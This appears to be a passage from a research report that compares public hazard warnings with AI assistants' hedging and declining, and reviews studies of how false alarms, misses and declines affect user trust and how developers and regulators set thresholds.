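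False alarms can also harm people without making them complacent. In Carnation, Washington, a dam-failure siren sounded by mistake eight times in four years. The first time, a crew working on the system set it off, and it blared for more than 40 minutes while residents feared for their lives. Nautilus reports that the repeated alarms left people with lingering stress and anxiety. Counting how many people obeyed the next siren would not measure this harm.

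### Missed warnings

Far less research deals with missed warnings, partly because false alarms outnumber them. Warnings precede about seven in ten confirmed US tornadoes. If each of those tornadoes had one warning, and three in four of all warnings were false, there would be seven false alarms for every tornado that came without a warning. The telephone survey included only one missed tornado, in the Bronx in 2010, which accounted for 17 of the 804 interviews. Missed warnings are also hard to study by survey because the people they harm most may be dead, in hospital or living elsewhere.

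Ripberger and colleagues' survey is the main exception. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the Weather Service and reduced people's intention to respond to future warnings. Dixon and colleagues did not find this effect of misses on compliance in their gauge experiment. The students in that experiment knew they could trust the miss-prone aid's alarms, but after a tornado that came without warning, people have no such assurance and may doubt the whole agency.

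Both mistaken and missing alerts occurred during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. An evacuation alert meant for a small area went to mobile phones across the whole county, which has more than nine million residents. Power cuts interrupted parts of the network, which stored some alerts and sent them out long after they were due. *From fire to fault*, a conference poster by Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues (2025), reports from a questionnaire that the county-wide mistake had little effect on trust in the system. The unhappiest respondents were those who had to evacuate and had received a late alert or none.

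The two groups had very different experiences, so this may not show that missed warnings do more damage than false alarms. People who fled a fire without an alert were in danger and would probably have been unhappy with the authorities anyway. The mistaken alert arrived while real fires were burning nearby, so many people may have seen it as a near miss. Trust was also higher among people who had received more alerts. The most trusted source was Watch Duty, an app whose map of the fires updated as they spread, which let people check an alert for themselves.

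None of these findings measures reliance. To measure it, researchers would have to find out whether people who have lived through a tornado that came without a warning check the sky more closely on stormy days. *Tornadoes Without Warning* comes closest, since it examined how weathercasters and the public judged the chance of a tornado when no warning was in force. But it interviewed only four weathercasters, and it mainly studied how well other alerts communicate the risk.

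Simmons and Sutter's results on advance warning concern the immediate harm of a late or missing warning, which is part of the penalty λ rather than r, the future harm of a miss. For public warnings, there is a disputed estimate of w and apparently no estimate of r.

### How people value the two kinds of error

In a laboratory experiment, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026, *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*) tested how much people would pay for warnings of differing quality. Participants knew how likely the bad event was, and the researchers varied how often the warning gave false alarms or missed the event. People offered less for worse warnings, but their offers fell by less than the theory predicted.

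The value of reducing false alarms or misses depends on how common the event is. Suppose a flood threatens a warehouse on 10 of 100 days. Raising the false alarm rate by 10 percentage points adds nine false alarms, because a false alarm can occur on any of the 90 safe days. Raising the miss rate by 10 points adds only one miss. When the event was unlikely, participants didn't reduce their offers enough for extra false alarms, and when it was likely, they didn't reduce them enough for extra misses. Ugarov and colleagues conclude that people probably did not distinguish between the two errors. Neither attitudes to risk nor skill at updating probabilities could fully explain the results.

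This is compatible with the strong feelings about missing alerts in Los Angeles. Laboratory participants chose a warning system by its error rates, while people in Los Angeles judged one after it had failed them. The same person could treat a 5% miss rate as a minor defect when choosing a system and still be furious when a miss happens.

### Which findings could apply to assistants

If an assistant hedges one answer in ten, someone who asks it ten questions a day sees about 365 hedges a year. A southeastern county had about two false tornado alarms a year. We therefore can't tell from the tornado studies whether people still pay attention to the hundredth needless hedge, and the experiments with machine alarms are a better guide. The Israeli survey is more encouraging because people there had received missile alerts almost every day, but they had much more reason to keep paying attention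 to those alerts than a user has with a hedged answer about a film.

Users are also likely to feel less relief when a hedge proves unnecessary. People who shelter from a tornado that never comes are relieved to still have their house, while a user who checks with a pharmacist that ibuprofen and paracetamol are safe together has only spent ten minutes confirming that the assistant was right. Users may therefore be less patient with hedges on everyday questions than the surveys from the southeastern states, Kyushu and Israel suggest. The comparison is closer for questions about serious dangers, such as chest pain.

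AI assistants also have an equivalent of near misses. When a user asks about taking ibuprofen with another medicine, a test might mark "yes, you can take them together" as right and count a hedge as needless. The same hedge would be valuable to a user with a stomach ulcer, who should not take ibuprofen without medical advice. Users who understand why the assistant hedged may not think of it as a false alarm, even if the developer records it as one.

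People's estimates of how often false alarms occur don't match the actual rate, which is a reason not to rely on surveys that ask users how often an assistant hedges needlessly. Users see many more hedges than residents see warnings, so their estimates might be better, at least if they check the answers. Records of what users do after a hedge would be more useful. Developers can also assign different thresholds to users at random, which weather services can't do. That would remove the differences between counties that make the tornado studies so hard to interpret. Data on harm, equivalent to Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures, would be difficult to collect, though, because developers seldom find out what happened after a conversation.

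The findings on missed tornadoes give some support to the idea that confident wrong answers could also make users less likely to heed an assistant's hedges. But the findings come from a survey about a hypothetical warning, so they only justify testing the idea. Dissatisfied users can also switch assistants more easily than weather services, so a developer who studied only the remaining users would miss the people whose trust fell furthest.

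Publishing an assistant's false alarm and miss rates could mislead users if they treat the two as equally important. Suppose an assistant would get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. A 10-point increase in its false alarm rate adds 95 needless warnings, while a 10-point increase in its miss rate adds five missed warnings. These changes are equally bad only if a missed warning is 19 times as bad as a needless one. Publishing the expected number of each error per 1,000 questions would make the comparison easier.

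## How users of assistants adjust their trust after each kind of error

Users notice every time an assistant declines to answer, but they seldom learn whether it needed to, because they have no answer to check. They may never discover that an unhedged answer is wrong, because it looks the same as a right one.

The earlier assistant, with a d' of 1.5 and a penalty of 4, would get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all. Instead, it gives 45 wrong answers and declines 336 questions, 181 of them needlessly. At that penalty, the wrong answers and the needless declines do about equal harm in total. But a user who checks one plain answer in ten would find only four or five of the errors while seeing all 336 declines, and could easily decide that the assistant is far too cautious, even though its threshold is optimal.

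### Learning without knowing the outcome

In the experiment on hard medical questions by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw no uncertainty information did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. Those who saw a score for each step of the reasoning searched less overall, but they searched about twice as often when the answer was wrong (0.34 searches per question) as when it was right (0.16).

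Trust also affects which errors users notice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted a chatbot more gave more accurate final answers when it was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. An assistant's wording can discourage checking too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that writes "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday" without linking to the notice. Asking where the notice says that or disputing the date is likely to expose any mistake, but the user may carry on without doing either.

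Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested directly how much the missing feedback matters. Students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the largest experiment, the model argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the right answer the student was most confident about. The table shows how many students gave up that answer.

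| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row is not statistically significant. Students who weren't shown the right answers showed no sign of relying less on an assistant that had just misled them four times. The same pattern appeared when the assistant gave only a one-line hint, which is closer to an ordinary assistant's mistake because it involves no attempt to persuade. When students were shown the right answers, 25% followed a wrong hint after four right ones and 6% after four wrong ones. When they weren't, the shares were 19% and 16%.

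Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an assistant starts high and falls with evidence of errors, rather than building up. This fits their earlier experiments, in which the last question was one the student felt unsure about. Even without any feedback, about 89% of students accepted the assistant's answer to it, so a good record could not raise acceptance much. A good record did seem to raise acceptance on the questions students were surest of, where 67% of those who had seen the record confirmed switched to the assistant's answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. These students gave up a right answer for a wrong one, so a reliable assistant's rare errors may each do more harm.

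Even users who count errors accurately can misjudge how often an assistant is right. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and each new user checks its first two answers. Of these users, 64% see two right answers, keep checking, and eventually arrive at the correct figure. The other 36% see at least one error and give up, with an average estimate of 44%. The average estimate across all users is therefore 67%. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and never finds out that most stoves are cold. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias also arises when people with a bad impression of something try it less often but don't avoid it completely.

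Users can also trust an assistant too much. Someone who trusts it and stops checking its answers keeps using it but discovers no more errors, so an overly favourable impression can last as long as the overly unfavourable impression of someone who stopped using it early.

### After a wrong answer comes to light

The standard experiment on confident errors is a betting game described in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023). Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence percentage from a simulated AI. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then saw the result.

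For the first ten questions in an experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the AI was usually more confident when it was right. One group then saw five wrong answers in a row, each given with 70% to 100% confidence, before the AI returned to its earlier pattern. This group's bets averaged 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. They also varied the number of confident errors.

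| Confident errors in a row | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
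| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

The fall in bets after a single error was not statistically significant. After five errors, bets were still about 1.5 cents below normal more than 25 questions later. Further errors didn't reduce bets more, but they continued to reduce earnings. Up to question 40, people who saw nine errors bet only 15% less than the control group but earned 43% less, mainly because they became worse at judging which answers were right. Perhaps they no longer knew what the AI's confidence meant. By the end, their judgement had partly recovered, but their bets had hardly changed.

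Another group saw five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence, which made them strong, needless hedges. This group's bets fell less than those of people who saw confident errors, and Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that users are more forgiving of underconfidence. But the two groups' earnings differed little. People earned 4.2 cents per question after the needless hedges and 4.0 after the confident errors, compared with 5.2 in the control group. Over the remaining 45 questions, people lost about 9 cents for each needless hedge and 11 cents for each confident error, roughly the largest possible bet on one question.

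These are rough estimates of w and r, the future harm of a needless warning and of a wrong plain answer. If the two are about equal for declines as well, they move the best threshold towards 50%. With λ = 4, setting both to 2 lowers it from 80% to 67%. Both estimates may be too high, because few users outside the game see five similar errors in a row within minutes and learn the result of each immediately.

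Newer experiments suggest that people cope better with errors that follow a consistent pattern. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people saw a simulated AI's judgement of which colour of dot was most common, and its confidence. They guessed whether the AI was right and learned the result each time. When the AI was consistently overconfident, people accepted 62% of its errors in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. Those with an underconfident AI learned just as well, and their overall accuracy rose from 62% to 88%.

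Learning was much harder when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% of people had not learned the pattern in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Users may therefore be able to adjust to an assistant that always hedges too much or too little, if they see the outcomes. They would have to learn again if an update changed how readily it hedges.

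Trust also falls less in some experiments than the betting game would suggest. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, they could have bid up to about 45, 35 and 25 cents without expecting to lose money. Bids were therefore low even after one failure, but they were only 6 cents lower after five, compared with the 20 cents that the success rates would imply. Participants may have bid cautiously because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves. Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly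 more than failures on hard ones.

Comparisons between users who have and haven't seen an error can be misleading. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people revised their estimates on 10.7% of tasks that came just after advice they probably considered an obvious mistake, and on 22.0% of other tasks. Most of this gap arose because people who rarely changed their minds saw more of these apparent mistakes. When the researchers compared each person's own tasks and controlled for other differences, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points and was no longer significant. A developer who looked only at usage records could blame a wrong answer for distrust that already existed.

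In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants reported that experiences with false statements by AI had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of those reporting a significant loss had not known that models make things up until the survey showed them an example, so their distrust came from learning that this type of error exists. They had presumably met it before without noticing.

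Good results after an error should help trust recover. In an experiment in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who saw the outcomes tended to trust the AI more over time, but less just after a bad experience. An explanation may speed up recovery. *When Robots Say No* (2025) tested this with 38 people whose trust in a robot fell because of something it did. By the end, trust averaged 7.89, nearly its original level, among those who received an explanation and 6.21 among the others. The experiment was small, and an assistant can only explain an error that it or the user has noticed.

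### Spread to other subjects

Confident errors in one subject can also lower users' trust in an assistant on another, although a user who catches a mistake about medicines might reasonably trust it no less on grammar. Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and mathematics questions and put confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Users' bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with errors and by more than half as much, 0.53 cents, on the other.

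*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found a similar effect in beliefs about accuracy. In the study, 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures, and its accuracy differed between the tasks. When people rated its accuracy 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. People then revised their expectations in the right direction, but only about half as fast as the evidence justified.

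People who have learned that an assistant is good at grammar may begin by trusting it too much on travel. A series of mistakes about films could also make users doubt its reliable answers about medicines. Some carry-over is reasonable when people know nothing about the new subject, because a model that is poor at one task may be poor at another, but they are slow to replace that first guess.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports, by contrast, that students using a general-purpose AI agent set their trust separately for each task, and trusted it less with actions that were irreversible and visible to other people. Both findings can be true, since someone can carry over an impression of an agent's accuracy from one task to another and still refuse to let it send an email. That impression may matter more when the agent is only answering questions, because no such action is involved.

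One system's errors can also reduce trust in others. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. If an assistant's errors have the same effect, some of the future harm r would fall on other developers.

### Satisfaction with declines

People can dislike an assistant's declines without losing trust in it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 general questions each, with replies prepared in advance using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw only answers. The others saw two or four declines, with or without a reason. The reason given was either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the answers were wrong.

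Participants were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong answers, then declines. The published differences imply average satisfaction of about 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4, respectively. Participants rated the wrong answers 0.8 points less accurate than the right ones on a five-point scale, so they weren't simply fooled by them.

If a developer used these ratings as scores and set a decline at 0, a right answer would score about 2.3 and a wrong one about 1.6. Users would in effect be rewarding mistakes, with a penalty λ of about −0.7. Training a model to maximise satisfaction would then never favour declining. Nahar and colleagues warn about this because developers often train models on people's preferences between replies.

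Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a decline from 1.23 to 1.91 in the groups that saw only two declines. In the groups that saw four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not a significant change. Perhaps the reasons sounded less convincing when people had seen each of them twice. Even in the groups that saw two, a decline with a reason scored about a point lower than a wrong answer.

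Declining some questions did not make the assistant's remaining answers seem more accurate. Nahar and colleagues suggest that users don't take declining as a sign that the assistant is careful about what it answers. In this experiment, however, the declines replaced right and wrong answers equally, so the remaining answers were still only 50% accurate, and participants were right not to trust them more. The experiment didn't test how people would respond to an assistant whose declines replaced mostly wrong answers.

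Declining also made no significant difference to the five groups' average ratings of the assistant on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. But people with a strong need for definite answers rated the assistant that never declined 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. These people were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they may have had the most to gain from an assistant that declines.

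Participants had not asked the questions themselves and lost nothing by believing a wrong answer. Someone who took naproxen with ibuprofen on an assistant's advice would probably be less satisfied with the answer than a volunteer who only read it. The ranking could therefore change when errors have real consequences, though only for users who find out about them. The 50% error rate is also far higher than most users would accept, and may have lowered satisfaction with every answer.

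### The wording of a decline

Nahar and colleagues' result on reasons follows earlier work on how to decline a request. They report that Wester and colleagues (2024) found people considered a brief denial more frustrating and less useful than a more informative one. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate 3,840 replies to potentially harmful requests. The best alternative to full compliance was to give general information without actionable details, which cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The wording of the reply mattered far more than the user's reason for asking.

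Zheng and colleagues studied safety refusals, so their results may not apply to declines, but the same approach might work. If the assistant can't tell whether a user's tablets are safe with ibuprofen, it could still explain that some painkillers belong to the same group as ibuprofen and that a pharmacist can check the ingredients. That would help the user, as long as the general information is right.

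Zheng and colleagues also found that nine leading models rarely declined in this way unless told to. The reward models they tested, which score replies during training, rated such declines too low. A deployer who wants them may therefore have to ask for them explicitly.

### Taking advice after a decline

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people will use an assistant's next answer, which their satisfaction doesn't show. In the study, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. After each initial choice, they saw any advice the AI gave and could change their minds. One group always received advice. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and for two of the decisions it replied "No advice available."

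The AI's advice was always sound, the researchers chose at random which decisions it declined, and participants never learned whether their own choices were good. Any effect on later decisions therefore came from having an adviser that sometimes declines, not from better advice.

| How people rated their own financial skills | Later advice accepted: AI always advised | Later advice accepted: AI sometimes declined |
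|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall in the second row was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' responses was. About three-quarters of the participants were in the second group, so the two changes almost exactly cancel out. A developer who tested the same policy on everyone and looked only at the average would have found no effect.

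Declines seem to have stopped self-rated experts from becoming less willing to take advice. When their initial choice was poor, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the experiment and 41% later, while those who experienced declines accepted it 61% of the time early on and 67% later. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing an AI's advice with their own judgement, and that a decline gives them a rest. People who are less sure of themselves get no such relief, because they still have to make a difficult decision, now without help.

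Ratings of mental effort support this account. Self-rated experts reported an effort of 2.64 out of 5 when the assistant always gave advice and 2.14 when it occasionally declined, while the other group reported 2.81 in both cases. But the measured reduction in effort accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the experts' 15-point increase in acceptance. The experts also didn't become significantly more confident in the advice, so they apparently did not take the declines as evidence that the rest of the advice was better.

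The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of declining. In cases where the AI declined to advise one group, it told the other group to switch to a particular option that was no better than the best alternative. People who had already chosen well could have found this advice pointless and begun to ignore the AI. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between how often the AI disagreed with experts and how much of its later advice they accepted, but they studied so few experts that they could have missed a modest one.

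People may also read a decline as information about the question itself. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians worked out the causes of patients' respiratory failure with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. When it withheld predictions, the clinicians missed more diagnoses and undertreated patients compared with their own performance without the AI. Developers usually assume that people in this situation decide as they would without any AI. The causes that the AI did mention may have come to mind more easily and made the others seem less likely.

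Declining still reduced the harm from inaccurate predictions. The problem appeared only among clinicians with no previous experience of AI. Those who had used AI before may have understood what a missing prediction meant, or they may have differed in other ways. This is a reason for developers to make assistants explain what a decline means. For example, saying "I can't tell whether these tablets interact" is safer than leaving the tablets out of a list of known interactions.

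### Satisfaction, stated trust and behaviour

Each type of measure can give a different impression of the same error. The table compares them for the main experiments.

| What people experienced | Satisfaction | Stated view of the assistant | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines unrelated to errors | Lower than for a wrong answer | No clear change on average | Self-rated experts accepted more later advice |
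| Wrong plain answers, without learning the outcome | Higher than for a decline | Less accurate | No less likely to accept the next answer |
| Wrong plain answers, after learning the outcome | – | Less reliable and less likeable | Less likely to accept the next answer, and smaller bets |
| Needless hedges, after learning the outcome | – | – | Smaller bets, but larger than after confident errors |

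Jones and colleagues found the clearest gap between what people say and what they do. In their second experiment, students who never learned the right answers still rated the assistant's mistakes as more frequent if it had always been wrong (4.0 out of 7) than if it had always been right (3.0). But nearly equal shares of the two groups accepted its final answer (89% and 90%, respectively). A survey alone would have suggested that these students were becoming more careful, but their choices showed no sign of it.

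In the experiments with feedback, misses reduced reliance on plain answers, as the alarm research predicts. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students accepted the answer of a consistently wrong assistant in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. But misses reduce reliance only if users notice them, and most users of assistants are more like the students who never learned the right answers. For errors that stay hidden, r may therefore be small, even though the immediate harm λ is the same.

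It is less clear whether misses also reduce compliance, meaning how much users heed hedges. In the betting game, people became worse at judging the AI's answers after it made confident errors, which suggests that they used its confidence less well in general. This would be expected if wrong plain answers make people take hedges less seriously. But the published averages combine high- and low-confidence answers, so people could have become worse mostly at judging the confident ones.

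Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms also made people rely less on the absence of an alarm. There is little sign that needless declines similarly reduce trust in the answers an assistant does give. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants didn't rate plain answers as less accurate after seeing declines. In the one by Wolczynski and colleagues, self-rated experts took more advice, though the less confident group may have taken slightly less. Neither experiment measured compliance with the decline itself, such as whether people looked for the answer elsewhere.

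These experiments also could not test Meyer's prediction that users will check plain answers less when declines make those answers more accurate, because the declines in them were unrelated to errors. A test would need declines that remove errors and enough feedback for users to notice the improvement. Without that feedback, users may keep judging the assistant by how often it declines, which they can see.

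## Who should set the thresholds

Every threshold implies a penalty λ for wrong answers. Earlier sections took this penalty as given, but somebody has to choose it. That could be the company that trained the model, the pharmacy chain whose website offers the assistant, the person with the headache or a public body.

### How developers' policies treat uncertainty

The companies that train the models set most thresholds today, and several publish documents describing how their models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that these documents are increasingly important in governance, but that there is little independent guidance on writing them.

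OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The revision is organized around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

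The first version of the Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The earlier derivation of the two cut-offs for hedging and declining assumed this order (1 > h > 0 > −k > −λ). But a ranking doesn't determine a threshold. Under this one, λ could be 1 or 99, for example, and a model that cannot hedge would need to be 50% sure to answer in the first case and 99% sure in the second.

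The Spec also determines who can change a behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that higher levels override lower ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. (OpenAI calls the companies that build products on its models "developers"; this report calls them deployers.) The writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the February 2025 version made "Express uncertainty" only a guideline, the weakest level, and put avoiding factual errors one level higher.

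Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged in the latest version and that context alone can still override a guideline. Unless OpenAI has since given the rule on uncertainty more authority, a deployer could remove most hedges without mentioning them, by asking for short, confident replies. A user could do the same by writing "just give me your best guess".

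Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. The January 2026 version asks Claude to acknowledge its uncertainty when relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Deployers can change many of Claude's defaults, and users can change some. But whatever the deployer wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. This protects users from declines they wouldn't notice. The constitution doesn't specify how sure Claude should be before it answers, and asking for calibration doesn't settle that, because a perfectly calibrated assistant could answer when it is 60% sure or decline when it is 90% sure.

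Neither company's models follow these documents perfectly. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that Claude's replies might not always live up to the constitution. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. OpenAI also said in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the revised version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). A model's actual threshold comes from its training, and possibly nobody chose it. For example, researchers had to find GPT-4o's balance point of about 77% confidence by experiment.

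### Laws and sector rules

No law or sector rule appears to specify how sure a general-purpose assistant must be before it answers. The European Union's AI Act comes fairly close, requiring high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their providers to declare that level in the instructions. But it gives no number, and most everyday conversations with an assistant fall outside its high-risk categories. Accuracy also doesn't determine the threshold, since two equally accurate models can differ greatly in how readily they decline.

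Regulators have been more specific about medical devices that do one job. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. For the main trial, Abràmoff and colleagues set minimums in advance. The system had to detect the disease in more than 85% of patients who had it and rule it out in more than 82.5% of those who didn't. It achieved 87% and 91%.

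A system that flagged everybody would fail the minimum for specificity, and one that flagged nobody would fail the minimum for sensitivity. Meeting both requires a d' of about 2, so the minimums test the detector as well as its cut-off. Setting such minimums for an assistant would be much harder. IDx-DR answers one question about one disease, and a positive result always means seeing an eye specialist. An assistant answers questions about thousands of subjects, and what the user does next is often unknown.

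### A change of threshold in tornado warnings

A public body can also change its threshold without clearly saying so. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) examined the US weather service's record from 1986 to 2016. They call their approach archaeological because they infer what the organization valued from its past warnings.

The share of tornadoes that drew a warning before they formed rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011. New radar probably improved detection in the early 1990s, and later in that decade forecasters seem to have lowered their threshold. The share fell to 63% in 2012 and was 50% by 2016. (The 2016 figure is 64% if we also count tornadoes that drew a warning only after they had formed.) False alarms also became less common while d' stayed about the same, which means forecasters were still about as good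 at recognizing tornadoes but were waiting for more evidence.

Brooks and Correia suggest that the Service was responding to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one in Joplin, Missouri. There had not been the same pressure over severe thunderstorm warnings, and they hardly changed in 2012. The tornadoes before and after the change were similar in strength and duration. If the storms had become harder to forecast, false alarms should have become more common, but they became less common.

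The threshold was only one cause, because the usual length of a warning also fell from 45 to 30 minutes at the same time, which reduced the share of tornadoes warned in advance. That share fell most for weak tornadoes, so the drop from 70% to 50% probably overstates the loss of protection.

Brooks and Correia know of no research that estimates the harm done by each of the two errors. But we can use their model to work out roughly how much weight the forecasters' decisions gave to each error. Brooks and Correia assume that one in ten of the storms that forecasters consider produces a tornado. The table applies this rate to 1,000 storms, with a false alarm ratio of 75% before the change and a d' of 1.25 both before and after.

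| | Before: 70% of tornadoes warned in advance | After: 50% warned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes warned in advance | 70 | 50 |
| Tornadoes missed | 30 | 50 |
| False alarms | 210 | 95 |
| False alarm ratio | 75% | 65% |
| False alarms as bad as one missed tornado | About 8 | About 4 |

On these figures, the Service accepted 20 more missed tornadoes to avoid about 115 false alarms. The trade-off at each cut-off, shown in the table's last row, suggests that the Service came to treat a missed tornado as about half as bad, relative to a false alarm, as it had before. The estimate is rough because it depends on a one-in-ten assumption that Brooks and Correia call arbitrary, and on the threshold being the only cause of the change. Still, such a shift is a decision about how much protection people should get, and researchers had to reconstruct it years later.

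The Service has official goals for the share of tornadoes detected, the false alarm ratio and advance warning time. Brooks and Correia recommend setting the goals for detection and false alarms together. The same applies to assistants, because a developer could halve needless declines just by moving the threshold. An announcement that gives only one of the two error rates can't show whether the model improved.

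### One alert for people with different costs

People who get the same earthquake alert can need very different thresholds. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated ten million earthquakes and an ideal warning system that knows each one's size and location immediately. The system still makes many errors, because the shaking at any one place often differs from the forecast by a factor of two.

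Whether an alert is worthwhile depends on r, the damage it can prevent divided by the cost of acting on it. Minson and colleagues give the example of a printer whose presses would jam in an earthquake, causing $1,000 of damage, and who would lose $200 by shutting them down. For the printer, r is 5. For somebody who only has to get under a desk, r might be 100. At the other extreme, an emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant costs more than $250 million, so r may be low. Their formula for the share of preventable losses that a user saves, after subtracting the cost of acting, can be written as

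saving = share of damaging earthquakes caught × [1 − 1/(r × share of alerts that are true)]

The table applies this to their results for users who suffer damage when the ground's acceleration exceeds 20% of gravity.

| Alert when the chance of damage reaches | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that are false | Saving if r = 2 | Saving if r = 5 | Saving if r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 70% | −49% | 24% | 71% |
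| 50% | 72% | 31% | 8% | 20% | 28% |
| 90% | 98% | 6% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

An alert at 10% is the best of the three for the person who can get under a desk, but it leaves the user with an r of 2 worse off than having no alerts. Lowering the threshold to 5% would raise the first person's saving to 80%, even though 79% of alerts would be false. Minson and colleagues therefore argue for finding the best strategy for each user. They assume that people act on every alert, so their calculation may favour low thresholds too much if false alarms make people less likely to respond.

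In practice, public earthquake alert systems use a few fixed thresholds. On the US West Coast, phone apps and Google's Android system send alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more to places where people are expected to feel at least weak shaking. The government's emergency alerts, which reach phones without an app, require at least magnitude 5 and light shaking. Android sends a "Be Aware" message for weak shaking and a "Take Action" message, which includes advice on protection, for moderate shaking.

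*Great expectations for earthquake early warnings on the United States West Coast* (Bostrom, McBride and colleagues, 2022) reports a February 2021 survey that asked more than 3,000 adults in California, Oregon and Washington what level of shaking an alert would be useful for. About 62% chose weak or mild shaking, although many scientists had proposed warning only of damaging earthquakes. These preferences were closer to the actual system, since most of the 62% chose mild shaking, which is about the level that triggers the government's emergency alerts, and only 5% wanted alerts for earthquakes too weak to feel.

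These preferences may also change with experience. Most participants had never heard of the warning system, and only California had it running statewide. Surveys in New Zealand and Japan, where many damaging earthquakes had recently struck, found that people wanted alerts only for stronger shaking. Bostrom and colleagues suggest letting people opt in to lower thresholds through an app, at least while alerts are rare, without changing anyone else's alerts.

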